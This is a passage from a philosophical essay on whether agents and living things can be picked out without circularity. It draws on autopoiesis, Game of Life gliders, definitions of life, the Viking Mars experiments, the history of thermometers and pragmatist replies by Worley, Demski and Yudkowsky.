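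Montévil and Mossio's definition looks stricter, since the flame makes neither the wick nor the wax. But the flame does help form the candle's rim, as Michael Faraday explained in his lectures on the candle. Rising hot air draws in cool air, which keeps the outside of the candle solid and leaves a rim around the pool of melted wax. The rim holds the flame's fuel, and the flame keeps the air moving. If we count the air current and the rim as constraints, each seems to depend on the other. Montévil and Mossio could reply that the current depends on the rim only indirectly, because the wax still has to climb the wick and burn. But how direct a dependence looks varies with how many steps we list. Mossio and Bich (2017), in *What makes biological organisation teleological?*, call the status of systems like this controversial.

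The cognitive scientist Randall Beer has studied a case in which we can list every step. In the Game of Life, invented by the mathematician John Conway, each square of a grid is on or off. At every step, an "on" square stays on if two or three of its eight neighbours are on, an "off" square turns on if exactly three are, and every other square is off. A *glider* is a pattern of five "on" squares that changes shape and, after four steps, regains its original shape one square further along the diagonal. The squares never move, so different squares make up the glider as it travels.

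Beer, McShaffrey and Gaul (2024), in *Deriving The Intrinsic Viability Constraint of an Emergent Individual from First Principles*, traced how each local change in a glider makes others possible. They found a network of 352 processes joined by 5,912 links. Thirty-two of the processes depend on others but enable none, so they fall outside the closure. These processes involve material the glider sheds as it moves, rather like our bacterium's slime.

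Researchers who simulate living things usually decide in advance what counts as death, for example by choosing a minimum level for some chemical. Beer and colleagues instead derived the glider's limits from its own network. The 78 squares that cover a glider and its nearby surroundings allow 2⁷⁸ arrangements, of which about 1.44 × 10¹⁷ have a glider in the middle. A glider on an empty grid survives for ever, but it survives the next step in only about 1.83 × 10¹⁴ of these arrangements, or one in 786.

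Beer and colleagues did make other choices. They started with a glider by itself on an empty grid, so somebody had already picked it out, and they treated 16 different configurations, in any position, as the same glider. But the network excluded the shed material, which corrected their starting point. They also found that a glider's survival depends on different squares from step to step, including some in its environment, so we can't state the conditions for its survival by describing the glider alone.

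*The theoretical foundations of enaction* (Beer and Di Paolo, 2023) separates the glider's fragility into systemic, processual and thermodynamic fragility. A simpler pattern, the two-by-two block, also maintains itself. Each of its squares has three "on" neighbours, so the block never changes. If we switch off one square, the other three switch it back on at the next step. Because the block does nothing except repair itself, it would fail Barandiaran and colleagues' second condition. The glider might fail too, since a disturbance can change its direction but it doesn't seem to steer away from danger.

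### Viruses, cows and companies

A poliovirus outside a cell is a strand of genes in a protein coat. It makes nothing and lasts like a crystal, so it isn't autopoietic. Inside a cell, the cell's ribosomes read the viral genes and build an enzyme that copies them, so the genes and the enzyme depend on each other. By Montévil and Mossio's definition, these two constraints seem to form a closed set, with the ribosomes outside it, as the rock was outside our bacterium. By Maturana and Varela's definition, the virus probably still fails, because it relies on the cell's membrane to hold its parts together. The answer therefore depends on which definition we use and on whether we mean the particle or the infection, which may last only a few hours.

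A cow can't digest grass without the microbes in her stomach, and they depend on her for warmth and food. If each depends directly on the other, Montévil and Mossio's rule about the largest closed set would make them a single system. Mossio and Bich allow that partnerships between species, and even ecosystems, might be closed and have purposes. But most organisms have partners, so the largest-set rule could leave very few organisms with boundaries of their own.

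Montévil and Mossio therefore add a measure that comes in degrees. We start with a small volume inside one organism, enlarge it in steps and count the dependencies each step adds. For two cells living side by side, the steps might add 4, 9, 15, 0, 6, 10, 14 and 0. Each drop to zero marks the edge of a cell. We can also sort the dependencies by the distance over which they work, which should separate a microbe's chemistry from a cow's circulation. The observer has to choose where to start, and Montévil and Mossio acknowledge that this takes some prior knowledge of where the organisms are. They suggest treating that knowledge as a hypothesis and using the procedure to test it.

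They also argue that a single cell in an animal's body usually makes too little difference to count as a constraint, while a whole tissue does count. By the same reasoning, the population of microbes may be part of the cow's organisation even though no particular microbe is.

Lewis-Martin (2022), in *What kinds of groups are group agents?*, applies Barandiaran and colleagues' account to groups of people. He argues that a company can be an agent because it persists through changes of staff and constrains what they do at work. For example, Apple carried on after Steve Jobs died. He thinks a reading group is not an agent, because it does only what its members jointly intend. Tomczyk, in *I Act Therefore I Live?*, also thinks the enactive account can make sense of groups as agents, whereas accounts based on intentions can't. Montévil and Mossio, however, deny that a group in which some people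 hunt and others cook forms one closed system, because other processes come between the hunting and the upkeep of the group's members.

Lewis-Martin says that customers are not part of a business, just as the sources of an animal's food are not part of the animal. But by Barandiaran and colleagues' definition, whether the customers' activity is part of the business depends on which process we pick out. Suppose a village has one shop. The process "villagers eating" belongs to the shop's environment, because without the shop people would drive to the next town for food. But "villagers buying food at this shop" is part of the shop, because the buying would stop if the shop closed, and the shop would close if the buying stopped.

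### Picking out a process is not creating it

Defenders of self-individuation can reply that an observer who picks out a process doesn't create it. Barandiaran and colleagues call mutual dependence an objective criterion, and Lewis-Martin insists that agents are agents whether or not anyone judges them to be. A doctor can take a patient's pulse for 15 seconds or follow her bone density for a year, but neither choice makes her heart beat or her bones repair themselves. With most choices of what to observe, we also find no mutual dependence. For example, the pen and the lamp won't maintain each other however long we watch them.

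This reply is convincing for the cow and her microbes. There may be several closed networks of different sizes, and all of them may be real. We have to say which one we mean, but we have to do that whenever we talk about anything.

It is less convincing for the flame and the village shop, where whether we find a closed network depends on how we describe them. One process depends on another if stopping the second would stop the first, and whether the first has stopped depends on what we count as the same process continuing. If the villagers then drive to the next town, we could say that they have carried on shopping or that they have stopped, and where they go doesn't determine which we should say. This matters much less for the bacterium, because its enzymes have no other membrane to go to.

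### Organisation first

López-Díaz and Gershenson (2026), in *A Matter of Time*, also begin with organisation and treat Markov blankets as modelling tools to use afterwards. They think we should first ask which systems regenerate their own constraints, because pendulums, power grids, candles and organisms may all fit the same statistical description. Similarly, a flame, a hurricane, a thermostat and a cell can all behave stably, but the norms that govern their behaviour have different origins.

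They start from a model of a self-making cell that separates the fabrication of parts from their assembly, and add the different speeds at which constraints act, wear out and get replaced. By deleting relations from the model, they get a family of simpler organisations, which they use to separate four conditions:

- autonomy, in which a system regenerates its own constraints;
- goal-directedness, in which its activity favours its survival;
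- agency, in which it adjusts its dealings with the environment in anticipation of what may happen;
- open-endedness, in which it can rebuild the variables and norms on which its future survival depends.

By this standard, a cell that only maintained itself would not yet be an agent. López-Díaz and Gershenson think Barandiaran and colleagues' approach is too permissive because it relies on stability and compensation. They also acknowledge that the role an observer assigns to a structure can change with the scale and with what the observer wants to explain, so they ask researchers to state the scale and then test the claim by intervening. The observer still has to choose, but other people can check what follows from the choice.

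Ohmura, Carr and Kuniyoshi (2026), in *A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency*, want to explain how an agent can start an action instead of passing on an outside cause. They describe a system at two levels. Each quantity at the upper level summarises the physical details at the lower level, as an average does, so it can't change unless they change. But the system can switch between ways of combining these quantities, and the order of these switches can follow its own laws. Feedback then adjusts the physical details to match.

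For example, a heating system might first aim to keep the bedroom cooler than the kitchen and later to make them equal. The temperatures don't have to determine when it changes aim. Both aims compare one room with the other because Ohmura and colleagues think a fixed target, such as 20 degrees, relies on a scale that people have agreed on, and that no system could determine such a scale for itself.

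They treat the distinction between system and environment as a prerequisite, because a cause can come from inside a system only if the system already has an inside. We might be able to use their theory to determine whether a system starts its own actions once we know its boundary, but we can't use it to find that boundary.

### Whether persistence supplies a goal

Even if organisms make their own boundaries, we still need a reason to think that they have goals. Villalobos and Ward (2015), in *Living Systems*, point out that Maturana's original theory had no place for goals. Enactivists and classical autopoietic theorists agree about the circular organisation of living things, but only enactivists conclude that living things have purposes. Villalobos and Ward argue that this conclusion doesn't follow from the organisation alone. We don't say, for example, that a candle flame consumes wax because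 it seeks to preserve itself. They leave open whether enactivists could justify the conclusion in another way.

Barandiaran and colleagues argue from the fragility of organisms. A planet can't fail to obey the laws of nature, but an organism can fail to do what its survival requires, so there is something it ought to do. They quote the philosopher Hans Jonas, who held that an organism's intrinsic goal is "to be". But something can need a condition without trying to bring it about, as a snowman needs cold weather. An organism, unlike a snowman, acts to secure what it needs. This difference is relevant, but if we rely on it, we are judging the organism's goal partly by its behaviour, which usually fits more than one goal.

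In Quanta Magazine's *Is Life Just Different?* (2026), the biologist and philosopher James DiFrisco instead argues that natural selection made organisms goal-directed, and that the goal of a behaviour is whatever aspect of fitness it serves. He thinks the claim that organisms devise their own goals can't be tested, except in creatures that can report on their own minds. Sonia Sultan, a biologist whose work DiFrisco has criticised, replies that agency in her sense is a physical capacity that doesn't require conscious desires and that researchers can test for.

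The two accounts of the goal usually agree, because an animal has to stay alive to reproduce. They give different answers for a Pacific salmon, which stops eating, swims up a river, spawns and dies. The journey is a failure if the salmon's goal is to stay alive, but it may be a complete success if the goal is to reproduce.

In 2011 Cristian Saborido, Matteo Mossio and Alvaro Moreno suggested that reproduction fits the organisational account because it helps to maintain a larger system that lasts for more than one generation. The salmon's journey then serves this larger system, and persistence can still be the goal. But if we extend the boundary because spawning looks purposeful, we have used the goal to choose the boundary, as we predicted in step 5. To avoid this, a defender would have to show that the chain of parents and offspring is closed in its own right, by the test we applied to the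 bacterium.

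## Starting from clear cases, from a rule, or from both

When a definition of life includes candle flames, biologists usually tighten the definition rather than conclude that flames are alive. They have long argued about such definitions, and NASA has sent instruments to another planet to look for life. Life is therefore a good test case for the classical answers to the problem of the criterion, which start from clear cases, from a rule, or from both.

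### Mules, crystals and fire

In *Defining 'Life'*, Cleland and Chyba (2002) review the usual definitions of life. Definitions based on metabolism have trouble excluding fire, and those based on thermodynamics have trouble excluding crystals. Many researchers who study the origin of life instead define life as "a self-sustained chemical system capable of undergoing Darwinian evolution". This definition excludes mules, which are obviously alive but are sterile and so can't evolve in this sense.

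These objections assume that we already know that mules are alive and fires aren't. In *Why I stopped worrying about the definition of life*, Machery (2011) explains that they have to, because scientists who disagree about a definition of life disagree about the scientific concept. A counterexample therefore begs the question unless both sides accept it on other grounds, and Machery thinks only the everyday concept of life can provide them.

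This is particularism, and people are good at it. Gayon (2010), in *Defining Life*, quotes the scientist James Lovelock's observation that anyone looking down from a bridge can tell that a fish swimming against the current is alive, though it would be very hard to build a device that could. But intuition doesn't settle every case. Early microscopists weren't sure whether some specks were tiny creatures or lifeless grains jostled by the water.

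People often use a definition to decide doubtful cases. Machery mentions chemists who were trying to make molecules that copy themselves. They adopted the Darwinian definition of life and concluded that the copying should be exponential (1, 2, 4, 8 rather than 1, 2, 3, 4), because natural selection seemed to require it. Similarly, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Life*, doctors debated for decades and then adopted whole-brain death as their working criterion for death. They chose it without having learned any new fact that settled the matter.

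Using clear cases to correct a definition, and the definition to settle doubtful cases, requires knowing which cases are clear. A defender of the Darwinian definition could say that a mule is a "living entity" but not an example of "life". Cleland and Chyba reply that this distinction needs some justification besides protecting the definition. They also point out that anyone who dismisses a counterexample as unimportant is relying on a criterion that the definition doesn't contain.

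### Water before chemistry

Cleland and Chyba think this argument can't be settled yet. We can define "bachelor" by examining our own concept, because the category exists only through human interests, but we can't define water that way. Before molecular theory, people could only list water's obvious properties, such as being wet, odourless and thirst-quenching. Other liquids might share those properties, and people could argue forever about which ones were essential. Alchemists, for example, called nitric acid "strong water".

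Molecular theory settled the question by identifying water as H₂O, which covers ice and steam and excludes nitric acid. The identification started as a conjecture that chemists could test, and only later came to work like a definition. Cleland and Chyba argue that we are at the earlier stage with life, since we have no comparable theory of living systems. They don't promise that we will find one. If life isn't a natural category, how we define it will always be a choice about words.

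The water example also shows a way to avoid the circularity. Chemists had to start with samples that people already called water, but their theory explained why most of those samples behaved alike, and it made many predictions that had nothing to do with the word. They could therefore use the theory to overrule some of the original judgments.

Schoenmakers (2023), in *Scientific progress, normative discussions, and the pragmatic account of definitions of life*, replies that pessimists expect too much of a definition. They want conditions that separate every living thing from everything else, whereas scientists often want a definition that serves a particular purpose. He cites Tarja Knuuttila and Andrea Loettgers, who describe diagnostic definitions. Astronomers studying distant planets, for example, can measure little except the light that comes from them, so they use a minimal definition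 based on the gases that carbon-based life would probably produce. Knuuttila and Loettgers think even the vagueness of the Darwinian definition is useful, because it lets chemists and biologists with different ideas of "evolution" work together.

Alba Amilburu, Álvaro Moreno and Kepa Ruiz-Mirazo object that working definitions like these can't tell us what life is, or separate biology from the rest of science. Schoenmakers answers that biologists have explained a great deal without a sharp dividing line or a unified theory. This is a good defence, but it doesn't remove the circularity. An astronomer who finds the right gases still has to decide whether something alive produced them, and can't test the diagnostic definition just by applying it.

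### A dilemma and a family tree

Machery goes further than Cleland and Chyba and thinks that people should stop trying to define life. In the first part of his dilemma, he argues that defining the everyday concept is impossible, because people don't sort things by definition. Psychologists have found, for example, that people classify typical members of a category faster and more reliably than unusual ones. And if "murder" meant "kill" plus some further conditions, we would expect people to take longer to process it than "kill", but they don't. We could define life to fit some everyday judgments and ignore the rest, but there would be many ways to choose which to ignore.

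If the aim is instead to define a scientific concept of life, Machery thinks the task is possible but pointless, because each field will end up with its own definition and we can't say which of them tells us what life is. Researchers who study the first living things want a lenient definition that covers very simple chemical systems. Researchers who claim that a computer program is alive need a demanding one, because their claim would be unimpressive if the program only met a lenient one.

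The second half of this dilemma is less secure than the first because it relies on a forecast that the fields won't converge. Machery supports this forecast by saying that nature rarely offers only one useful way to classify things. He may be right, but a successful general theory could still bring the fields together.

In 2020 the philosopher Carlos Mariscal and the biologist Ford Doolittle proposed giving up the category of life instead. They use "Life" as the name of one historical individual, made up of the last common ancestor of all organisms on Earth and all its descendants. Belonging to Life, like belonging to a family, depends on ancestry rather than resemblance, so mules belong and fires and crystals don't. If we find something on another planet with a separate origin, we can ask how much it resembles Life, but which resemblances matter will depend on our interests, and there will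 be no further fact about whether it is really alive.

This deals with the old counterexamples, but a dead mule has the same ancestors as a live one, so we can't tell from descent what is alive now. An earlier paper with a similar view, *Life on Earth is an individual*, treats something as alive when it keeps itself going through metabolism, which brings back a criterion of the usual kind. The proposal also has no obvious counterpart for agents, since the disputed cases, such as thermostats, companies and bacteria, don't belong to one family tree.

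### What the Viking landers found

In 1976 two NASA landers, Viking 1 and Viking 2, tested the soil of Mars for life. Each carried three biology experiments that looked for metabolism. Each also had a gas chromatograph–mass spectrometer, which heated soil and identified the organic (carbon-based) molecules it released. The table combines results from *The Viking Biological Investigation* (1976) and from *What Is Life*, a later discussion of how to search for life on other worlds.

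| Instrument | What it did | What it found | If the soil was heated first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pyrolytic release | Exposed soil to light and radioactive carbon gases | A little of the gas became organic material | No such change |
| Gas exchange | Added water vapour, then a nutrient solution | A burst of oxygen within 2.8 hours | The oxygen still appeared |
| Labeled release | Added nutrients containing radioactive carbon | Radioactive gas came off | No such release |
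| Gas chromatograph–mass spectrometer | Looked for organic molecules | None, at about one part per billion | Not applicable |

The heating was a control, because enough heat kills microbes and a reaction that survives it probably isn't biological. By that standard, the oxygen seemed to come from a chemical reaction, but the labeled release result seemed to come from life. Harold Klein, who led the biology team, wrote in 1978 that without the other instruments, scientists would almost certainly have taken that result as presumptive evidence of biology.

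The missing organic molecules changed most people's minds. According to *On Mars*, NASA's history of the project, the Viking scientist Gerald Soffen could have accepted organic molecules without a positive biology result, but he didn't think a positive one could indicate life without organic molecules. Cleland and Chyba say the spectrometer wasn't designed to detect life but came to serve as a life detector with a biochemical definition of life built in.

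daviddarling.info's *Vikings search for life on Mars* adds that the scientists had agreed before launch to count a positive result from any one of the three biology experiments as the discovery of life. If so, they started with a rule and dropped it when it gave an answer they couldn't believe.

Members of the team drew different conclusions from the same data. Gilbert Levin, who ran the labeled release experiment, thought each new test had made a chemical explanation harder to find. Vance Oyama, who designed the gas exchange experiment, thought chemistry could explain all the results. He attributed the gas exchange and labeled release results to peroxides and similar compounds in the soil, and the pyrolytic release result to a reddish carbon compound formed from atmospheric gases. Klein compared the problem to a steak, which decomposes into much the same products whether somebody eats it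 or drops it in acid. In *The Viking biological experiments on Mars*, he suggested that oxidants might account for all the reactions.

The evidence from the spectrometer has since become weaker. Cleland and Chyba report that it might have missed as many as a million bacterial cells per gram of soil. In 2008 another lander found perchlorates, salts that probably destroyed organic molecules when Viking heated the soil. *An organics-forward approach to searching for life on Mars* reports that researchers then reanalysed the Viking data and found traces of chlorobenzene, which probably formed when organic molecules reacted with those salts. Later rovers have also found organic molecules.

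Some scientists have therefore reconsidered whether Viking found life. The Indian Express' *Viking 1 at 50* (2026) reports that the astrobiochemist Steven Benner thinks Viking more likely than not found microbes, at roughly 1,000 cells per gram, a thousandth of the number the spectrometer might have missed. Ben Clark, a member of the original Viking science team, replies that unusual minerals could have produced the positive result. He also says the nutrients may have been wrong for microbes that live on hydrogen or sulfate, so a negative result would also have been weak evidence.

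All the Viking scientists would presumably have accepted a Martian bacterium as alive, but they disagreed about what would show that one was there. One instrument contradicted another, and choosing between them required a reason to trust one more, which is close to Sextus Empiricus's original puzzle. Still, each experiment assumed something about Martian biology, for example that microbes would respond to water and to particular foods. *Habitability on Early Mars and the Search for Biosignatures* blames the results on "the manner in which the life question was posed".

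The conclusion also depends on how likely life seemed beforehand. Drake, in *Has NASA already found life on Mars?*, says that astrobiologists have long followed Carl Sagan in treating life as the hypothesis of last resort, and that most experts still think Viking found no definitive signs of it. Two people can agree about the experiment and still disagree about whether it found life. If the labeled release result were ten times as probable with microbes in the soil as without them, someone who began by giving microbes a chance of 1 in 1,000 should now give them about 1 in 100, while someone who began with even odds should now be 91 per cent confident.

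### The life form before the organism

The philosopher Michael Thompson has argued that we can't describe something as an organism without relying on an idea of its kind. He set out the argument in a 1995 essay and developed it in his book *Life and Action* (2008). An amoeba that divides has reproduced, while a person whose skin cell divides has replaced a little skin. The two divisions can look much the same under a microscope, so Thompson argues that we have to know how things of this kind live to tell which is happening.

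He calls such a kind a *life form*, and says we describe it in sentences like "the mayfly breeds shortly before dying". Such a sentence can be true even if most mayflies die before they breed, so it isn't a claim about averages. To call something an organism, we have to be able to describe it as eating, growing, reproducing or doing something else that living things do. If those descriptions depend on its life form, then calling it an organism already places it under one. But we learn about life forms by observing organisms, which gives us another circle.

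The main objection to Thompson comes from evolutionary biology, which explains organisms through variation and descent and doesn't seem to need a standard form for each kind. Male side-blotched lizards, for example, come in three types with different throat colours and different ways of finding mates, and none is obviously the standard male. A defender of Thompson can reply that a life form may include variation, and that evolutionary theory describes organisms as reproducing, so it depends on the kind of description he has in mind.

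This reply is reasonable, but the amoeba example may show less than Thompson wants. We could also tell an amoeba's division from a skin cell's by looking at the surroundings, since the skin cell depends on a body and the amoeba doesn't. We could investigate these physical surroundings without first knowing the kind of life form. Even if we need some idea of the life form first, it can be a rough guess. A biologist who finds an unfamiliar creature can assume that it feeds through the hole at one end, and change her mind if she finds that the hole only expels waste.

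### Adjusting the cases and the rule together

Nelson Goodman described this kind of revision in 1955. He thought we justify rules of reasoning by checking them against the inferences we accept, and justify those inferences by checking them against the rules. John Rawls later applied the method to justice and called the result *reflective equilibrium*, which is the best-known form of the coherence answer.

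We can use this method to define life. The rule "living things can evolve" conflicts with the judgment that a sterile mule is alive, and we are surer about the mule. So we change the rule to "living things are produced by populations that can evolve". A bird's nest now qualifies, so we add that a living thing must have a metabolism. This excludes viruses outside cells. We may accept that because we never felt strongly that they were alive, and then the rule agrees with our judgments about cases.

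But someone who felt strongly about viruses would have reached a different conclusion. A rule and our judgments about cases can also agree stably and still be wrong. In 1980 the philosopher Stephen Stich and the psychologist Richard Nisbett pointed out that many people commit the gambler's fallacy, expecting black after a long run of red, and that some might still accept both the inference and the rule behind it after careful thought. Norman Daniels and others recommend a wider equilibrium, which also includes background theories such as probability theory. This helps when a well-tested theory is available, but Cleland and Chyba think we lack one for life.

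### How thermometers improved

In *Inventing Temperature* (2004), the philosopher of science Hasok Chang describes a case in which people started without a reliable standard and ended up with a very good one. To trust a mercury thermometer, we need to know how mercury expands as it gets hotter. But to find that out by experiment, we seem to need a thermometer that we already trust. Scientists got past this in several stages:

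1. They started with the feeling of hot and cold. It was crude, but people mostly agreed that boiling water is hotter than snow.
2. They made thermoscopes, devices in which a fluid moves when it warms up, but with no numbers. People trusted these because they mostly agreed with sensation, and then used them to correct it. If we take one hand out of hot water and the other out of cold, and put both into lukewarm water, the hands disagree. A thermoscope in the same water gives one reading.
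3. They looked for fixed points to put numbers on the scale. Boiling water turned out to be less steady than they had hoped. Jean-André De Luc removed the dissolved air from some water and heated it to about 112 °C before it boiled. Steam was steadier, and a Royal Society committee recommended using it in 1777.
4. They compared fluids. If we mark 0 at freezing and 100 at boiling and divide the space between them evenly, a thermometer filled with water reads only about 27 when one filled with mercury reads about 50. In the 1840s Victor Regnault found a way to test thermometers without knowing the true temperature. He checked whether instruments of the same type agreed with one another. Mercury thermometers made of different kinds of glass disagreed at high temperatures, while thermometers filled with air at different densities agreed closely, so he preferred air.
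5. William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, defined temperature through the theory of ideal heat engines, with no reference to any particular substance. He and James Joule then measured how far real gases depart from the ideal, which allowed physicists to correct the air thermometer.

Chang calls this process *epistemic iteration*. Each stage starts by accepting an earlier standard and produces a better one that can correct the first. He judges progress by aims such as precision and consistency, since nobody could compare thermometer readings directly with the true temperature.

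Mathematicians use a similar procedure to find the square root of 2. They guess a number x, take the average of x and 2/x, and repeat with the result. Starting from 1, this gives 1.5, then 1.4167, then 1.4142. Starting from 10 takes more steps but gives the same answer, so the procedure can correct a bad first guess. But starting from −1 leads to −1.4142, which is also a square root of 2, and further steps never reach the positive one. Our thermostat likewise had two pairings of boundary and goal that each fitted well.

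### Whether agency has anything like this

For agency, we have something like the first stage. Most people would rank a person above a dog, a dog above a thermostat and a thermostat above a rock. We might even treat the person and the rock as fixed points.

The later stages depended on measures that could disagree but came to agree. Today the pressure of a gas, the electrical resistance of a platinum wire and the glow of hot metal all give nearly the same temperature, though they depend on different physical processes. Researchers have also proposed several different tests of agency, but these disagree even about familiar examples. Orseau and colleagues classify the trained network that picks AlphaGo's moves as an agent, because its behaviour can be predicted so simply from its goal. Kenton and colleagues generally wouldn't, because its policy no longer changes after training. Barandiaran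 and colleagues would exclude it too, because it doesn't maintain itself.

Regnault's method might still help, because it doesn't require different types of test to agree. We could take one test, change the details that shouldn't matter and see whether the result stays the same. Some of the tests fail this check. MacDermott and colleagues' measure gave the clockwork mouse a different score when we moved the boundary from the toy to its spring. The classification of Orseau and colleagues' moving triangle changed from device to agent when they allowed agents to change goals.

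However, Regnault knew that the kind of glass in the thermometer shouldn't affect the answer, because everybody agreed that he was measuring the temperature of the bath. We can't so easily say that the choice of boundary shouldn't affect an agent's score. If the toy and its spring are two different things, they may rightly get different scores, just as two baths can have different temperatures. We would have to know already that both boundaries pick out the same agent before we could treat a change of boundary like a change of thermometer.

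Disagreement between tests can also mean that they measure different things. In the eighteenth century, Joseph Black noticed that melting ice absorbs a lot of heat while the thermometer stays at the freezing point. He concluded that heat and temperature are different quantities, so one instrument did not have to measure both. The word "agent" may likewise cover several properties, such as pursuing a goal, learning from a change in the world and keeping oneself in existence. Researchers could investigate this by running all the tests on the same systems, with the same boundaries and variables, and checking which results are correlated.

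## Whether an observer's purpose can end the circle

People who repair heating systems can't wait for researchers to agree on a test of agency. An electrician looking for a faulty switch treats our thermostat's control box as what is trying to keep the living room warm. An engineer estimating the winter electricity bill treats the box, heater and living room as one system that keeps itself warm. Both can do their work without showing that the other has drawn the boundary in the wrong place.

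The pragmatic answer to the circle is to choose whatever boundary and goal serve the purpose at hand. According to step 5 of the circular argument, we usually choose a boundary by asking what the system is for. A pragmatist instead asks what *we* are trying to do, draws the boundary to suit, and only then looks for the system's goal, so the goal no longer has to determine the boundary.

### Purpose in place of proof

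Gordon Seidoh Worley, who writes about epistemology and AI safety, defends a very general version of this answer. He thinks nobody can solve the problem of the criterion. In his view, methodism is a kind of particularism, because the methodist takes a test on trust as the particularist does a case, and the sceptic also assumes something, because she needs a reason to prefer scepticism to the alternatives. In *The Origin of Uncertainty*, Worley concludes that we can't proceed without assumptions we can't justify, that these assumptions make our knowledge uncertain, and that we choose the ones that help us do what we care about. In his 2026 book *Fundamental Uncertainty*, he infers that the truths we can know depend partly on what we care about.

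Worley denies that this lets people believe whatever they like. He thinks most of us should usually want beliefs that predict what we will observe, but he counts prediction as one purpose among others. He therefore expects that any natural abstractions Wentworth finds will be natural only for minds that want to predict things, though that is a very large group.

In *The Purpose of Purpose*, he explains purpose itself in terms of feedback. A sensor reads a system's outputs and sends a signal to a controller, which changes the system's inputs. Together they push the system towards a target, and Worley thinks that having a purpose just is this process. He separates a purpose from a goal, which someone can reach and be done with. Living to 100 is a goal in his sense, while staying alive is a purpose that can last as long as the person does. (We have been using "goal" for both.)

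Feedback also gives him a reason to think that purposes shape knowledge. A sensor's signal must leave out most facts about the thing it measures, and which facts it keeps depends on what the circuit is for. For example, a smoke alarm and a thermostat on the same wall respond to different facts about the same air.

However, we can't start from this account, because it already needs a boundary. We can't say what a system's outputs are, or where its sensor is, until we have separated the system from everything else. When Worley finds no feedback in a thing, he looks at something larger. A spoon has no feedback of its own, but the person who shaped it corrected her work as she went. This sensibly explains why spoons have purposes, but he has widened the boundary until a purpose appeared, so he is again using each to find the other. The account is also very broad. Worley's examples include fundamental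 physics, because physical interactions keep the universe from flying apart, and by that standard the marble in the bowl has a purpose too.

A pragmatist doesn't have to accept this theory. The electrician wants the heating to work, and she can use that to choose a boundary whether or not anyone can explain what wanting is.

### What a practical person has to know

Every kind of pragmatism faces the objection that we can't tell what is useful without already knowing some facts. Suppose ants keep getting into a kitchen. The owner can treat each ant as an agent and spray the ones she sees, or she can treat the colony as an agent and put down a slow poison that the workers carry home. The poison usually works better, but only because ants feed one another and a queen keeps replacing the workers that die. If the owner doesn't know this, she can't work out from her purpose which boundary to choose.

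She could guess, see whether the ants come back, and try something else if they do. But then she has to trust her eyes. Worley could say that she trusts them because doing so has worked, but that is another claim about the facts. So usefulness doesn't look like a foundation for all our knowledge.

An observer's purpose works better as an answer to the narrower question about agents. The owner needs to know about food and eggs, and she can know about them without knowing whether a colony is *really* an agent. She can therefore take those facts for granted without going in a circle.

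People also find things out with no particular use in mind. A surveyor can map a valley without knowing who will buy the map. Some idea of what matters guides her choice to record heights rather than soils, but the height of each hill doesn't depend on that choice, so a purpose can determine which question someone asks without determining the answer.

### Four problems under one name

Abram Demski, an AI alignment researcher, argues that Worley's framing of the problem merges four separate problems: answering the sceptic, avoiding circular justification, explaining where knowledge comes from, and deciding what to believe. Someone who has dealt with one may then think she has dealt with all four.

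Demski thinks the sceptic is no threat to people who work with probabilities, because they never claimed to be certain of anything. The puzzle about justification is the regress of reasons. Its assumptions can't all be true, so we should give up at least one instead of treating the result as a paradox. Where knowledge comes from is a question for science, and circularity can be a useful test of the answers. A theory of the brain ought to explain how brains came up with the theory. A theory in which every concept needs its own ready-made cell will have trouble explaining how anyone thought of it. None of this tells us what to believe, which Demski regards as the central question of rationality.

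Worley accepted much of this. He replied that he was most interested in where knowledge comes from, and that he had confused the problem of the criterion with an uncertainty he thinks underlies it.

We can divide the question about agents in the same way, and an observer's purpose helps with some parts more than others.

| Question about agents | What an observer's purpose adds |
|---|---|
| Can we be certain that anything is an agent? | Very little, though few purposes require certainty |
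| Can we justify a boundary before we know the goal? | A reason for the boundary that doesn't mention the system's goal |
| How do people in fact pick out agents? | Part of an explanation, since people notice what matters to them |
| Which things should we count as agents? | An answer for each purpose, but none that holds for all of them |

The electrician has a good reason to draw her boundary around the control box, but that gives the engineer with the electricity bill no reason to draw it there.

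### Who is observing?

Purposes belong to agents, so the pragmatic answer needs at least one agent before it can identify any others. The difficulty goes like this:

1. To say that the control box is an agent, we need a boundary, and an observer's purpose supplies it.
2. Only an agent has purposes, so the observer is an agent.
3. To say that the observer is an agent, we need a boundary around her, and somebody's purpose has to supply that too.
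4. So we need another observer, and another after that.

Barandiaran and colleagues used a similar regress to argue that a genuine agent must distinguish itself from its surroundings. The regress can also arise with the thermostat. Suppose the electrician works for a firm with a maintenance contract. If she is the observer, the purpose is to find the faulty switch, and the boundary goes around the control box. If the firm is the observer, the purpose may be to keep the house warm as cheaply as possible, and the boundary goes around the box, heater and room. We must therefore identify the observer before we can say which boundary the observer's purpose favours.

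*Fundamental Uncertainty Chapter 7*, a draft chapter of Worley's book, traces nearly everything people do to survival or reproduction, so all human observers may ultimately share the same purpose. But survival and reproduction can conflict, as they did for the salmon. We also need a boundary to know whose survival we mean, since the firm may outlive the electrician.

### Rebuilding the boat at sea

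Another reply is that the observer can act without justifying herself first. Eliezer Yudkowsky defends a similar view about knowledge in general in his 2008 essay *Where Recursive Justification Hits Bottom*. He asks why we believe that the Sun will rise tomorrow, and keeps asking for reasons until he reaches Occam's razor, the principle of using the simplest theory that fits the facts. Occam's razor has worked before, but that is a reason to rely on it again only if the future will be like the past. Yudkowsky thinks we should still keep examining our principles, using the minds and principles we already have, because we have no others.

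The philosopher Otto Neurath compared people in this position to sailors who have to rebuild their ship at sea. They can replace any plank, but only while standing on the others. Demski adds that a reasoner can apply a good rule without knowing what the rule is. For example, a program that updates its beliefs by a built-in formula doesn't need any beliefs about the formula.

This seems right about the electrician, because nobody has to identify her as an agent before she can want the heating to work. The regress would stop her from acting only if each observer had to wait for the next one's approval.

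But people who start with different assumptions may not reach the same conclusions. Yudkowsky imagines creatures who think that the more often something has happened, the less likely it is to happen again. If we ask why they trust a principle that has always failed them, they say that it has never worked before, so it should work now. Their principle supports itself as well as ours does. Yudkowsky argues elsewhere that no argument could persuade every possible mind, so failing to persuade these creatures is no objection to our way of reasoning. Still, two observers of a thermostat could each keep revising their views carefully and never agree on a boundary.

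This reply also creates a problem for the pragmatist. If the electrician has a purpose whether or not anyone observes her, then at least one agent has a goal that nobody assigned. The pragmatist then has to explain why the same isn't true of a dog or a bacterium. Enactivists would say it is, because living things draw their own boundaries.

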